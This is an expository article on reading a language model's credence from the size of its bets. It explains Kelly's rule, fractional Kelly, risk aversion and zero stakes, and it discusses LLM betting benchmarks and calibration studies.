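# Reading a Model's Probabilities from the Size of Its Bets

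## What does it mean to read a probability from a bet?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can place bets, and some researchers now treat the size of those bets as a measure of how sure a model is. Suppose a model has 1,000 coins and bets 200 of them, at even odds, that an answer is right. It gains 200 coins if the answer is right and loses 200 if it is wrong. What probability did the model give to the answer being right?

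The 200 coins are the stake, the 1,000 coins are the bankroll, and their ratio, 0.2, is the stake fraction, written f. The unknown is the model's credence, p, which is the probability it assigns to an outcome, whether or not it states one. The expected gain on this bet is 200p − 200(1 − p), or 200(2p − 1). The factor 2p − 1 is the edge, the expected gain per coin staked. It is positive only when p is above 0.5, so a bettor that wants more coins will take the bet only if it thinks the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

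Willingness to bet sets a lower bound on the bettor's credence. The size of the bet should narrow the estimate further, since a nearly certain bettor has reason to stake more than a wavering one. Kelly's rule, a 1956 formula for growing a bankroll over many bets, prescribes staking a fraction 2p − 1 of the bankroll at even odds, where p is the probability of winning. If a bettor follows this rule, a stake of one fifth implies a probability of 0.6. That probability may still be a poor forecast. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 60% of the answers given a probability of 60% are right.

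Most real markets do not offer even odds. On Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges for betting on events, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The market price, q, is the probability at which such a purchase breaks even. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which tests trading programs on these markets, tells the model in a prompt that a contract at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Even odds correspond to q = 0.5. At other prices, the side of a bet no longer shows which outcome the bettor expects. For example, someone with a credence of 0.35 in Yes has good reason to buy Yes at 25 cents, even though they think No is almost twice as likely.

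### Belief measured by odds

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed using bets to measure belief in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently and set it out at length in 1937. Ramsey first considered measuring how strongly a belief is felt, but rejected this because people feel hardly anything about their firmest beliefs. In *The subjective theory*, a chapter on both men's work, the philosopher Donald Gillies describes eating a slice of bread with a very strong belief that it will nourish and not poison, but no particular feeling about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and proposed measuring it by offering a bet and finding the lowest odds the person would accept.

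Gillies describes the procedure as a game between a psychologist, Ms A, and her subject, Mr B. Mr B names a number q, his betting quotient on some event, before Ms A chooses the stake S, which may be positive or negative. Mr B pays qS and receives S if the event happens. If his credence is p, his expected gain is S(p − q), so he expects to lose if q is above p and S is positive, or if q is below p and S is negative. Since he does not know which sign Ms A will choose, his safest choice is to name p. Ramsey and de Finetti also showed that a person's betting quotients avoid a guaranteed loss if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. De Finetti tried the method on students, who gave quotients for Italian football matches. He also let the porter take part, who knew the most about football and nearly always did best.

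In this scheme, the size of the stake can distort the probability read from a bet. Gillies requires the stake to be small relative to Mr B's wealth, because it would be unreasonable for a man with £500 in savings to risk all of it on tomorrow's rain, however likely he thought rain was. Ramsey worried that very small stakes would also distort the result, because people are reluctant to bother about trifles. He developed a theory of utility (a scale of how much a person values each outcome) so that stakes could be in utility instead of money. De Finetti kept to money, at least in his early papers, and Gillies sides with him.

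The model with 1,000 coins is in the opposite position to Mr B, because the experimenter has fixed the odds and the model picks the stake. Anything the bet can show beyond p > 0.5 must now come from the size of the stake, which Ramsey and de Finetti wanted to keep from affecting the measurement and which fear of loss directly influences. Their argument for honesty doesn't apply here either. Mr B has a reason to name p and no other number, but the rules of an even-odds bet don't make a stake of 200 coins more truthful than a stake of 300.

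### From belief to stake and back

A bettor always has a staking rule, even if they could not say what it is, that turns the difference between their credence and the market price into a stake. Inferring the credence from a bet means running that rule in reverse, which is possible only if the reader knows the rule and the rule gives different stakes for different credences. In the 200-coin example, a bettor who follows Kelly's rule has a credence of 0.6. One who stakes half of what Kelly's rule prescribes has a credence of 0.7, because the full Kelly stake would have been 400 coins. One who bets 200 coins on anything they think is more likely than not could have any credence above 0.5.

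*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes Raven-Agent, a trading program that estimated the probability of a payout on Polymarket, compared it with the price, computed the edge and proposed a stake. The researchers then replayed its archived decisions under several staking rules, with the same forecasts and prices. One rule put $10 on every trade that passed the risk checks, so the stake did not depend on the size of the edge. Under another, quarter-Kelly (a quarter of the Kelly amount), the stake grew with the edge but also depended on the time left until the event, the liquidity of the market and the rest of the portfolio. Someone who saw only the dollar amount would need to know those other factors to work back to the forecast.

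*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found that the choice of betting rule also had a large effect on returns, even though the forecasts stayed the same. It compared several ways of dividing a fixed budget among bets, using forecasts by 18 models that each covered at least 600 events with known outcomes.

In both of these studies people wrote the staking rule, so anyone with the code can reverse it, but there is no such code when a language model writes its own stake. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, faced the same problem with a simpler action, declining to answer a question. They modelled it in two stages, in which the model forms a confidence and a policy then compares that confidence with a threshold. They could estimate the threshold because they had already measured confidence in a separate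 run where the model could not decline. If all we have is one stake, we know neither the credence nor the rule that turned it into that stake.

### How a language model places a bet

In most experiments the bet is a short piece of text. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) casts the model as an expert gambler with 1,000,000 LLMCoin, a fictional currency. The model bets at even odds on whether six other models answered each of 25 questions correctly. For every bet it writes a yes or no, a whole number of coins between 1 and 100,000, and a rationale of at most 20 words. The paper's sample record shows a bet of 14,800 coins, with the rationale that the arithmetic looks easy.

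Other prompts spell out the staking rule. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) gave models a fictional $100 and a market price, told them to form their own estimate of the probability, and in one version instructed them to size the bet by Kelly's rule. A warm-up about a coin toss included worked examples for a market price of 0.25, with a stake of $13.3 on Yes for an estimate of 0.35 and $13.3 on No for an estimate of 0.15. The stake on No should be $40 under Kelly's rule, so a model that copied the example would bet too little. Naming the rule in the prompt therefore does not guarantee that the model's stakes follow it.

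Some models bet in richer settings. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had models build their own forecasting programs for a season of English Premier League football and place stakes from a simulated bankroll through a software tool. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models real accounts of $10,000 on Kalshi, with a limit of 15% of the account on any one market. Real money may well make no difference to a model, which cannot spend it. The doubt is greater with fictional money, and Todasco concedes that the prompt did very little to convince the models that LLMCoin mattered.

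### Confidence without a bet

Three common methods get a probability out of a model without betting, and the result of each is an elicited confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate these methods with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for it. If the model replies "75%" when asked how confident it is, then 0.75 is its stated confidence. Wording and chance both affect the reply, so researchers take precautions. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports asking for each probability five times, in a prompt that mentions no actions or payoffs, and averaging the answers.

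Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence from how often it gives the same answer. A language model generates text by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 40 of 100 trials and Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola in the rest, its confidence in Fincher is about 0.4. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers per question and used another model to judge which ones matched the answer the model gives with the randomness turned off.

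A researcher can read a model's confidence directly from its token probabilities, without sampling answers. The researcher asks whether a statement is true, allows only T or F as a reply, and divides the probability of T by the combined probability of T and F. If the model puts 0.6 on T and 0.2 on F, with the remainder on other tokens, its confidence that the statement is true is 0.75.

These methods can give very different results. Pal and colleagues compared them by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and found 0.43 for token probabilities, 0.13 for stated numbers and 0.12 for sampling, though they ran the sampling only on the open models. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people talk about being sure, not how often such talk proves correct, and that the usual ways of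 asking for stated numbers produce systematic overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses prompts that present an answer as either the model's or the user's, and points to a bias towards the model's own work.

A bet provides a second reading of a model's confidence, taken under different instructions, to compare with the others. It requires the model to act on its confidence. This fits Ramsey's definition of belief and the way people now use models, as agents that spend money and call tools on someone's behalf. Todasco observes that a plain "yes" looks the same whether the belief behind it is 0.55 or 0.95, while a stake can distinguish the two. But the stake is also generated text. A model that has learned how people talk about confidence has presumably also learned how gamblers talk about money, so the objection to stated numbers applies to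 stakes with nearly the same force.

### A ranking, a forecast or a credence

A researcher who collects stakes may want any of three things from them, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The least demanding way to read a probability from a bet is to use stakes only to rank answers by confidence. This requires only that answers with larger stakes be right more often, as in Todasco's experiment, where the largest bets won about 99% of the time and the smallest about 74%. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The staking rule hardly matters here, as long as it stays the same and stakes rise with credence. Kumaran and colleagues make a similar point about token probabilities, which can be rescaled to improve calibration without changing their order and therefore the AUROC.

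A calibrated forecast requires more than a correct ranking. Suppose a cautious model with 1,000 coins bets 20 on answers that are right 75% of the time and 100 on answers that are right 95% of the time. Its bets rank the answers very well, but inverting Kelly's rule gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.55, both far too low. We can instead use the model's past results to read a 20-coin bet as 0.75 and a 100-coin bet as 0.95. This works without any theory of how the model bets, but it needs past bets with known outcomes, and it fails if the model starts betting differently or the questions get harder.

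Neither of these is the model's own credence. A model might hold a credence of 0.9 in answers that are right only 70% of the time. A perfect reading of its belief would return 0.9, which is a poor forecast. Correcting the figure to 0.7 would improve the forecast but misreport the belief. Keeling and Street also cite a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, in which case its calibration would not be evidence of what the model itself believes.

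It is unsettled whether models have credences at all. Keeling and Street think it plausible but find the evidence inconclusive, and even if credences exist, they say, the usual techniques may fail to track them. Pal and colleagues doubt that a model must have one fixed internal confidence on which it acts. The best evidence for credences comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who intervened on a model rather than only observing it. Gemma 3 27B declined fewer questions when they added a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence, and more when they added the opposite pattern. Something inside that model therefore functions partly as a credence. The same study found that stated confidence and token probabilities each capture only part of this internal signal, so a single number p may be a simplification.

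Keeling and Street also mention a behaviourist reading of credence, which doesn't require looking inside the model. On this reading, a credence is just the number that makes sense of a bettor's choices, so a model has a credence of 0.6 if 0.6 fits its bets, over many prices and stakes, better than any other number. A single stake of 200 coins can't establish that, because it fits a credence of 0.6 if the model follows Kelly's rule and 0.7 if the model stakes half of what the rule prescribes.

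## How does Kelly's rule link a stake to a probability?

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the rule while working on a problem about communication. His colleague Claude Shannon had defined a rate of transmission for noisy channels and shown that suitable coding could reach it with almost no errors. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) asked what that rate could mean when nobody codes the messages. He could have assigned a penalty to each kind of error, but he thought any such penalty would depend on things outside the channel. He instead made the receiver a gambler, who could profit directly from better information.

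The gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between equally matched teams, and can still bet on those games at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything and double the bankroll with each game. If the wire is right only 60% of the time, staking everything still maximises the expected bankroll, which after ten games is about 6.2 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten games and ending with 1,024 times the starting sum. A single loss leaves the gambler broke. Kelly instead proposed staking the same fraction of the bankroll each time, chosen to make the bankroll grow fastest in the long run.

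### From the odds to the stake

Let b be the net odds, so that a winning bet gains b coins for each coin staked. A bettor with credence p stakes a fraction f of the bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series of such bets a share p of them should win, so the average growth per bet, measured in natural logarithms, is

g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

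This is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth on a single bet. The bettor can therefore get the fastest long-run growth by maximising expected log wealth one bet at a time. At the maximum the slope of g is zero, which requires

pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

Multiplying out produces the term pbf on both sides. It cancels, and what remains is Kelly's rule:

f = (bp − (1 − p)) / b.

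The curve bends downwards everywhere, so it has no other peak. The numerator is the edge, and gamblers remember the rule as "edge over odds". If the edge is negative, the best stake on that side is zero.

For a contract that costs q and pays 1, the net odds are (1 − q)/q. Putting this into the rule gives the form that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, use for markets, and solving for p gives its inverse:

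f = (p − q) / (1 − q), so p = q + f(1 − q).

For a bet on No, the stake is f = (q − p)/q and the inverse is p = q(1 − f). The same stake can imply very different probabilities at different prices. A fifth of the bankroll on Yes implies 0.40 at a price of 0.25, 0.60 at a price of 0.50 and 0.84 at a price of 0.80. The faulty $13.3 stake on No in the warm-up by Pal and colleagues implies a probability of about 0.217, although the estimate behind it was 0.15.

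At even odds, b is 1 and q is 0.5, and the formulas shrink to

f = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + f) / 2.

The stake fraction now equals the edge. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives the same rule for an idealised blackjack game. Thorp was the first to use the rule in blackjack. For a bankroll of 1,000 coins, the rule works out as follows.

| Stake fraction | Stake | Implied probability | Coins after a win | Coins after a loss |
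|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.51 | 1,020 | 980 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.60 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.75 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 90% | 900 | 0.95 | 1,900 | 100 |

Each extra percentage point of stake raises the inferred probability by half a point, so a stake that is wrong by 10 points makes the inferred probability wrong by 5. A bettor who follows Kelly's rule stakes everything only at a credence of exactly 1, so a model that stakes everything is either certain or not following the rule.

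### Why the stake is an honest report

A bettor who picks both the side and the stake doesn't have Mr B's reason to be honest, but has another if its utility is logarithmic. Such a bettor values wealth by its logarithm, so doubling its bankroll is worth the same whether it starts with 10 coins or 10,000.

As the last two columns of the table show, a win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + f = 2p, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f = 2(1 − p). Its log wealth therefore changes by log 2 + log p after a win and by log 2 + log(1 − p) after a loss. Apart from the constant log 2, this is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) present the same bet as a split in *Every pooling rule has its world*. A bettor with 100 coins and a probability of 0.8 puts 80 on the event and 20 against it, and ends with 160 if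 the event happens and 40 if it doesn't. The 20 coins against the event cancel 20 of the coins on it, which leaves a net stake of 60. This is a stake fraction of 0.6, which implies a probability of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

Suppose the bettor's credence is p but it stakes as if it were r. By its own lights, it gives up an expected growth of

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

on every bet. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The bettor does best by its own standard if it stakes according to what it believes, even if it has no interest in informing anyone.

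A stake can accurately reflect a bettor's credence even when that credence is wrong. A bettor that gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads will stake a fifth of its bankroll on each toss. Those stakes correctly imply a credence of 0.6, but the bankroll will shrink by about 2% per bet.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that when the market price is q, a Kelly bettor who gives the event probability p has its wealth multiplied by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't, whichever side it bet on. Its log wealth therefore grows by its own logarithmic score minus the market's. Grady and colleagues conclude that a bettor can expect its log wealth to grow only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. In KellyBench, they used the change in log wealth after each matchday as the reward, so a model that maximised this reward would follow Kelly's rule.

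Kelly also noticed that when a bettor must spread the whole bankroll over the possible outcomes at fair prices, the best share for each outcome is its probability, so the bettor "ignores the posted odds". An experimenter who made a log-utility bettor divide all its coins between Yes and No could therefore read its credence from the split without knowing the price.

### How strong is the incentive?

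A bettor gains very little by staking exactly the best amount rather than an amount close to it. These are the expected growth rates at different stakes for a bettor with a credence of 0.6 at even odds.

| Stake fraction | Implied probability | Growth per bet | Share of best growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.0150 | 25% |
| 15% | 0.575 | 0.0188 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.0201 | none |
| 25% | 0.625 | 0.0188 | 7% |
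| 30% | 0.65 | 0.0147 | 27% |
| 40% | 0.70 | −0.0024 | all |

A bettor that stakes 15% of its bankroll when it should stake 20% lowers its growth rate by about 6%. Over 100 bets with the expected 60 wins, its bankroll grows 6.6-fold, compared with 7.5-fold at the exact Kelly stake. The exact bettor comes out ahead only if it wins at least 59 of the 100 bets, which happens about 62% of the time, so neither bettor could learn much about the right stake from its results.

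MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains why small errors have so little effect on the expected logarithmic score. The expected score is flat at its peak, so a small error lowers it by roughly half the error's square, multiplied by 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the credence. The multiplier is about 4 at a credence of 0.6 and 21 at 0.95, so the same error loses a confident bettor more growth. Reporting 0.925 instead of 0.95 loses about four times as much growth as reporting 0.575 instead of 0.60. But a bettor with a credence of 0.95 expects so much growth that this loss is only 1% of it.

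Large errors in probability are expensive. In one simulation, Tammet and colleagues gave a bettor two independent sources of evidence. The correct method was to multiply the odds from the two sources. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced growth by 0.089 bits per bet, where one bit is a doubling of wealth. After 100 bets, a bettor who averaged would have about 1/478 of the wealth of one who multiplied the odds.

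Overbetting is dangerous because gains grow in proportion to the stake, while the drag from losses grows with its square. For small stakes at even odds, growth is close to (2p − 1)f − f²/2, which peaks at the Kelly stake and returns to zero at twice that stake. Thorp gives the example of a coin that lands the bettor's way 53% of the time. At the Kelly stake of 6%, the bankroll takes about 385 tosses to double, and at a stake of 11.97%, growth falls to zero. At larger stakes the bankroll eventually heads towards zero, even though the coin favours the bettor. A ruinous stake can still give a tolerable estimate of the bettor's credence, since inverting a 12% stake gives 0.56, only three points above the true probability.

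Because of this flatness, a bettor with a credence of 0.6 that settles for growth within 7% of the best could stake anything from 15% to 25% of its bankroll. Reading its credence from the stake would then give a value between 0.575 and 0.625. That is precise enough for many purposes, but not for telling whether the bettor believes 0.59 or 0.61, because the stakes for those two credences would give it almost the same growth.

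### What does a zero stake mean?

Suppose a log-utility bettor can back either side of a question at fair odds, meaning that the prices of Yes and No add up to 1. It backs Yes if its credence in Yes is above the price of Yes, backs No if its credence is below that price, and stakes nothing only if the two are equal. At even odds, declining to bet therefore implies a credence of exactly 0.5, which is as precise a reading as any other stake gives. If the bettor can only bet that an answer is right, a zero stake at even odds shows only that its credence is 0.5 or less.

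Bookmakers make their odds less than fair by setting prices that add up to more than 1, and the excess is their margin. Suppose Yes and No each cost 0.52. Backing Yes is worthwhile only at a credence in Yes above 0.52, and backing No only at one below 0.48. A bettor whose credence falls between these values stakes nothing, so a zero stake shows only that the credence is somewhere in that interval, whose width of 0.04 equals the margin. The odds in KellyBench carry a margin of about 5.3%. On a two-way bet with that margin split evenly, a zero stake would fit any credence from roughly 0.47 to 0.53.

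With more than two outcomes, a margin can make even a positive stake misleading. Kelly pointed out that the best strategy may include bets with a negative expected gain, which a classical gambler would never place. *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions* (Long, 2026) gives a rule for finding them, which is that the bettor backs an outcome if its probability divided by its price exceeds the fraction of the bankroll kept in cash. Suppose a bettor gives the home win in a football match a probability of 0.5, the draw 0.3 and the away win 0.2, while the prices are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.37. The home win is underpriced, so the bettor stakes 28% of the bankroll on it. The bettor also puts 9% on the draw, despite thinking it overpriced, because a draw would otherwise lose the whole stake on the home team. A reader who inferred from that bet that the bettor's probability for a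 draw was above 0.33 would be wrong.

### Should anyone follow the rule?

Using Kelly's formula to infer a probability from a stake assumes that the bettor follows Kelly's rule. Mathematicians and economists have argued for decades about whether a sensible bettor would.

The case for the rule rests on its long-run results. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the mathematician Leo Breiman proves that maximising expected log wealth minimises the expected number of bets needed to reach a goal, in the limit as the goal becomes very large. A bettor whose strategy does not come close to this one eventually becomes infinitely poorer by comparison. Thorp presents these results as the rule's main attractions.

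Kelly wrote that his gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because of how he values money. He conceded that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the best stake would depend on how much the gambler minded being broke. He also imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return. At even odds, he would stake the same dollar whether his credence was 0.51 or 0.99, so nobody could work out his credence from his stake.

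The economist Paul Samuelson attacked the rule in a 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011), later reprinted in a collection on Kelly betting. He accepts that a Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer than a rival if the sequence is long enough, but argues that it does not follow that the rule maximises expected utility, or even comes close, for any finite number of bets. If utility is a power of wealth, Kelly's rule is suboptimal however many bets remain, because the rare sequences in which it does worse can matter more to the bettor than the common ones in which it does better. His 1979 paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), is written in words of one syllable and opens by granting that the log bettor will probably beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

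Defenders of the rule no longer contest this. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct but defends the rule as a practical tool. He simulated 1,000 sequences of 700 bets, each bet with an edge of 14%, starting from a wealth of 1,000. Kelly betting ended above the starting sum in 870 sequences and multiplied it more than a hundredfold in 166, but in the worst sequence it turned 1,000 into 18. A bettor can stake less to avoid such a loss without misjudging the probabilities.

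The remaining dispute is about what a bettor should want, and Samuelson's position creates the problem for inferring probabilities from stakes. Breiman's theorems show how to grow a bankroll, but they don't show that a particular bettor is trying to do so. A stake that departs from Kelly's rule isn't evidence of a mistake, since it may be the best stake for a bettor with different tastes.

Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) find in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that a long-run investor whose utility is a power of wealth chooses the same portfolio as a Kelly investor with distorted probabilities. The distortion is optimistic for investors who are less averse to risk than a Kelly investor and pessimistic for those who are more averse. For example, a bettor with a credence of 0.6 whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake 38% of its bankroll at even odds. A Kelly bettor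 would stake that much at a credence of 0.69, so an observer who inverts Kelly's rule will report 0.69 and cannot detect the error from the stake alone.

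## Does a small stake mean doubt or caution?

Many gamblers who know Kelly's rule stake less than it prescribes. Under fractional Kelly, a bettor stakes a constant share λ of the Kelly amount, and half is a popular choice. Beygelzimer and colleagues give two common reasons for staking less. Some bettors are cautious because they find the swings of full Kelly betting too violent, and others doubt their own probabilities.

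A stake alone can't show which of the two is at work. A bettor with credence p who buys Yes at price q and stakes λ times the Kelly amount puts down a fraction λ(p − q)/(1 − q) of the bankroll. Let p′ be a weighted average of the credence and the price, p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q. Subtracting q from both sides gives p′ − q = λ(p − q), and so

λ(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p′ − q)/(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the full Kelly stake of someone whose credence is p′. For a bet on No, the same step works with q in the denominator. A cautious bettor who believes p therefore places the same bet as a full Kelly bettor who started at p and then moved towards the market price. This holds at every price, so even a long record of stakes could not distinguish the two bettors if the second always gave the market the same weight.

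At even odds the fractional Kelly stake is f = λ(2p − 1), and its inverse is

p = 1/2 + f/(2λ).

At even odds, the stake of 200 coins out of 1,000 implies a probability of 0.60 under full Kelly, 0.70 under half Kelly, 0.90 under quarter Kelly, and 1 under one-fifth Kelly (λ = 0.2). A smaller λ is impossible for this stake, because a fractional Kelly bettor never stakes more than λ of the bankroll.

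Beygelzimer and colleagues also interpret λ as a share of the evidence. If a bettor's credence rests on t past trials, and it thinks the market has seen t′ others, a standard Bayesian update gives its own view a weight of t/(t + t′). A quarter-Kelly bettor thus behaves like someone who thinks the market has three times as much evidence. Such deference is often wise. In ProbabilitySports, an online contest, the plain average forecast beat 99.7% of the participants. The paper proposes that bettors raise λ when their forecasts do well and lower it when they do badly, in which case the same stake would imply different credences at different times.

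A model has less reason to defer to the odds when an experimenter has chosen to offer even odds, because the implied price of 0.5 is then not anyone's forecast. If the model still moves its credence towards 0.5, it isn't learning from a crowd, although its stakes would look the same as if it were.

### Kelly bet or update

Some people on the rationality forum LessWrong follow a norm of "bet or update", under which two people who disagree should either bet or revise their beliefs until they agree. In *Kelly Bet or Update?*, Abram Demski proposes that the bet should also be the right size. Someone who claims a credence of 0.9 should stake 80% of their bankroll at even odds. If they refuse, they should admit that their credence is lower or give a good reason why their utility is not roughly logarithmic. Demski grants that such reasons exist, such as needing a particular sum by a particular date,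 but doubts that they explain how little most people bet.

Demski at first also denied that doubt about one's own model could justify fractional Kelly. Suppose a bettor is 90% sure that its model contains no mistake, and pessimistically assumes that it will lose if there is one. A model probability of 0.55 then shrinks to 0.495, so the bettor turns down an even-odds bet. Fractional Kelly, by contrast, reduces the size of a bet but never changes the decision to bet.

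A commenter, Liam Donovan, replied that a mistake in the model doesn't make the event impossible, and that it would make more sense to fall back on the market's probability. At even odds, giving the model a weight of 0.9 and the market 0.1 yields 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. The Kelly stake is then 9% of the bankroll, nine tenths of the original 10%. Demski accepted the point and added it to the essay, along with a challenge to anyone who justifies quarter Kelly this way. Such a bettor gives their own view a weight of only 25%, and Demski asked whether they really think so little of it or are just afraid of losing.

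Bettors can usefully ask themselves whether a small stake reflects doubt or caution, but an observer who sees only the stake cannot tell. If everyone obeyed Demski's norm, inverting Kelly's rule would recover each bettor's final credence. But Demski finds the norm too risky for savings and suggests applying it to a separate fund of perhaps $100. Commenters gave other reasons to bet small: a bet can tie up money that the bettor could use elsewhere, several bets can fail together, and people who offer bets have usually thought harder about them than those who accept. The last reason could justify some deference to the person offering the bet, even when the odds are equal, because the offer is evidence.

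### Does uncertainty about a probability justify a smaller stake?

Suppose a bettor thinks a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. The bettor's credence in heads on the next toss is then 0.6. For any given stake, expected log growth is linear in the probability of heads, so averaging it over the two possible coins gives the same result as using 0.6. At even odds, the best stake is therefore 20% of the bankroll, the same as for a coin known to land heads 60% of the time.

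A 2013 paper by Baker and McHale, which Morse works through in *Fractional Kelly*, seems to contradict this. Baker and McHale fix the true probability p and let the bettor's estimate vary around it. The bettor multiplies the Kelly stake for each estimate by a constant k, and Baker and McHale look for the k that gives the highest average growth at the true p. When p is 0.7 and the odds are even, the best k is about a half if the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, and close to 1 if the standard deviation is 0.05. They prove that full Kelly (k = 1) is never best in this model if the bettor can back either side.

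The small-stake approximation for growth, (2p − 1)f − f²/2, explains why. If the estimates average p and have standard deviation σ, the average growth peaks at

k = (2p − 1)² / ((2p − 1)² + 4σ²).

For p = 0.7 this gives 0.50 when σ is 0.2 and 0.94 when σ is 0.05, in line with Morse's results. Errors in the estimate scatter the stakes around the best one, which slows growth. Shrinking every stake reduces the scatter. It also makes the average stake slightly too small, but this lowers growth only a little because growth is flat near its peak.

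*Never Go Full Kelly*, another forum post, recommends smaller stakes because of this result, and Demski disputed it at length in the comments. He and the post's author got different answers because they averaged using different win rates. The author assumed that bets win at the true rate p, whatever the bettor's estimate, and got a stake below full Kelly. Demski assumed that bets win at the rate the bettor estimates, and got full Kelly. He objected that a bettor who has to estimate p can't choose a stake by assuming that p is known. If events that the bettor rates at 70% happen only 60% of the time, it should lower its estimate to 60% and bet the full Kelly amount for that estimate.

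The author answered that the estimates were already calibrated. In Baker and McHale's model, the estimates are right on average but not calibrated. When the true probability is 0.7 and the bettor estimates 0.9, the bet wins only 70% of the time. A bettor who knew this would correct the estimate before betting. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) shows that the best fraction of Kelly to stake on a raw estimate equals the factor by which a Bayesian would shrink the estimated edge. *Optimal Betting* (2025) reports a similar result by Rising and Wyner for investments. If that factor is a half and the raw estimate is 0.70 at even odds, the bettor can stake half Kelly on 0.70 or full Kelly on 0.60, and either way it stakes 20% of its bankroll. If it shrinks the estimate to 0.60 and also stakes half Kelly, it stakes 10%, and an observer who inverts Kelly's rule will report 0.55.

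Uncertainty justifies a smaller stake when p is a raw estimate, but not when p is a credence that already accounts for the uncertainty. If p is a raw estimate, working backwards from the stake with Kelly's rule gives the corrected probability rather than p, and the observer probably wanted the corrected one anyway.

*Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) compared the two approaches in four simulated experiments of 2,500 races each. A bettor who knew the true probabilities achieved a total log growth of 27.5. Betting full Kelly on the single most likely estimate produced 18.1, and averaging over the uncertainty before betting full Kelly raised that slightly, to 18.5. Half Kelly reached only 13.3. Betting a fixed fraction was clearly a poor substitute for working out the uncertainty in these experiments, but the simulated estimates were fairly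 precise, so the results don't show that half Kelly bets are always too small.

### Reading the stake of a risk-averse bettor

Caution can also come from the bettor's utility. Economists often describe it by relative risk aversion, γ, with utility w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) for wealth w. At γ = 1 this becomes the logarithm, and the bettor follows Kelly's rule. With the bankroll set to 1, a bettor at even odds maximises the expected utility of ending with 1 + f or 1 − f. The best stake satisfies

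p(1 + f)^(−γ) = (1 − p)(1 − f)^(−γ),

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = ((1 + f)/(1 − f))^γ.

The left-hand side is the odds on winning. The fraction inside the brackets on the right is the odds that correspond to (1 + f)/2, the probability that Kelly's rule implies. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and it is zero at a probability of 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log-odds of p = γ × log-odds of (1 + f)/2.

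At a price of 0.5, a reader who knows γ can therefore correct the Kelly reading by multiplying its log-odds by γ. A stake of 20% gives Kelly odds of 1.5 to 1. If γ = 2, the corrected odds are 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69. At other prices, γ multiplies the difference between the log-odds of the Kelly reading and the log-odds of the price. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) derives the stake for any price.

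The table gives the credence behind three stakes at even odds, under five assumptions about the bettor.

| Bettor | Stake of 2% | Stake of 20% | Stake of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly (γ = 1) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| γ = 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Half Kelly | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| γ = 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Quarter Kelly | 0.54 | 0.90 | impossible |

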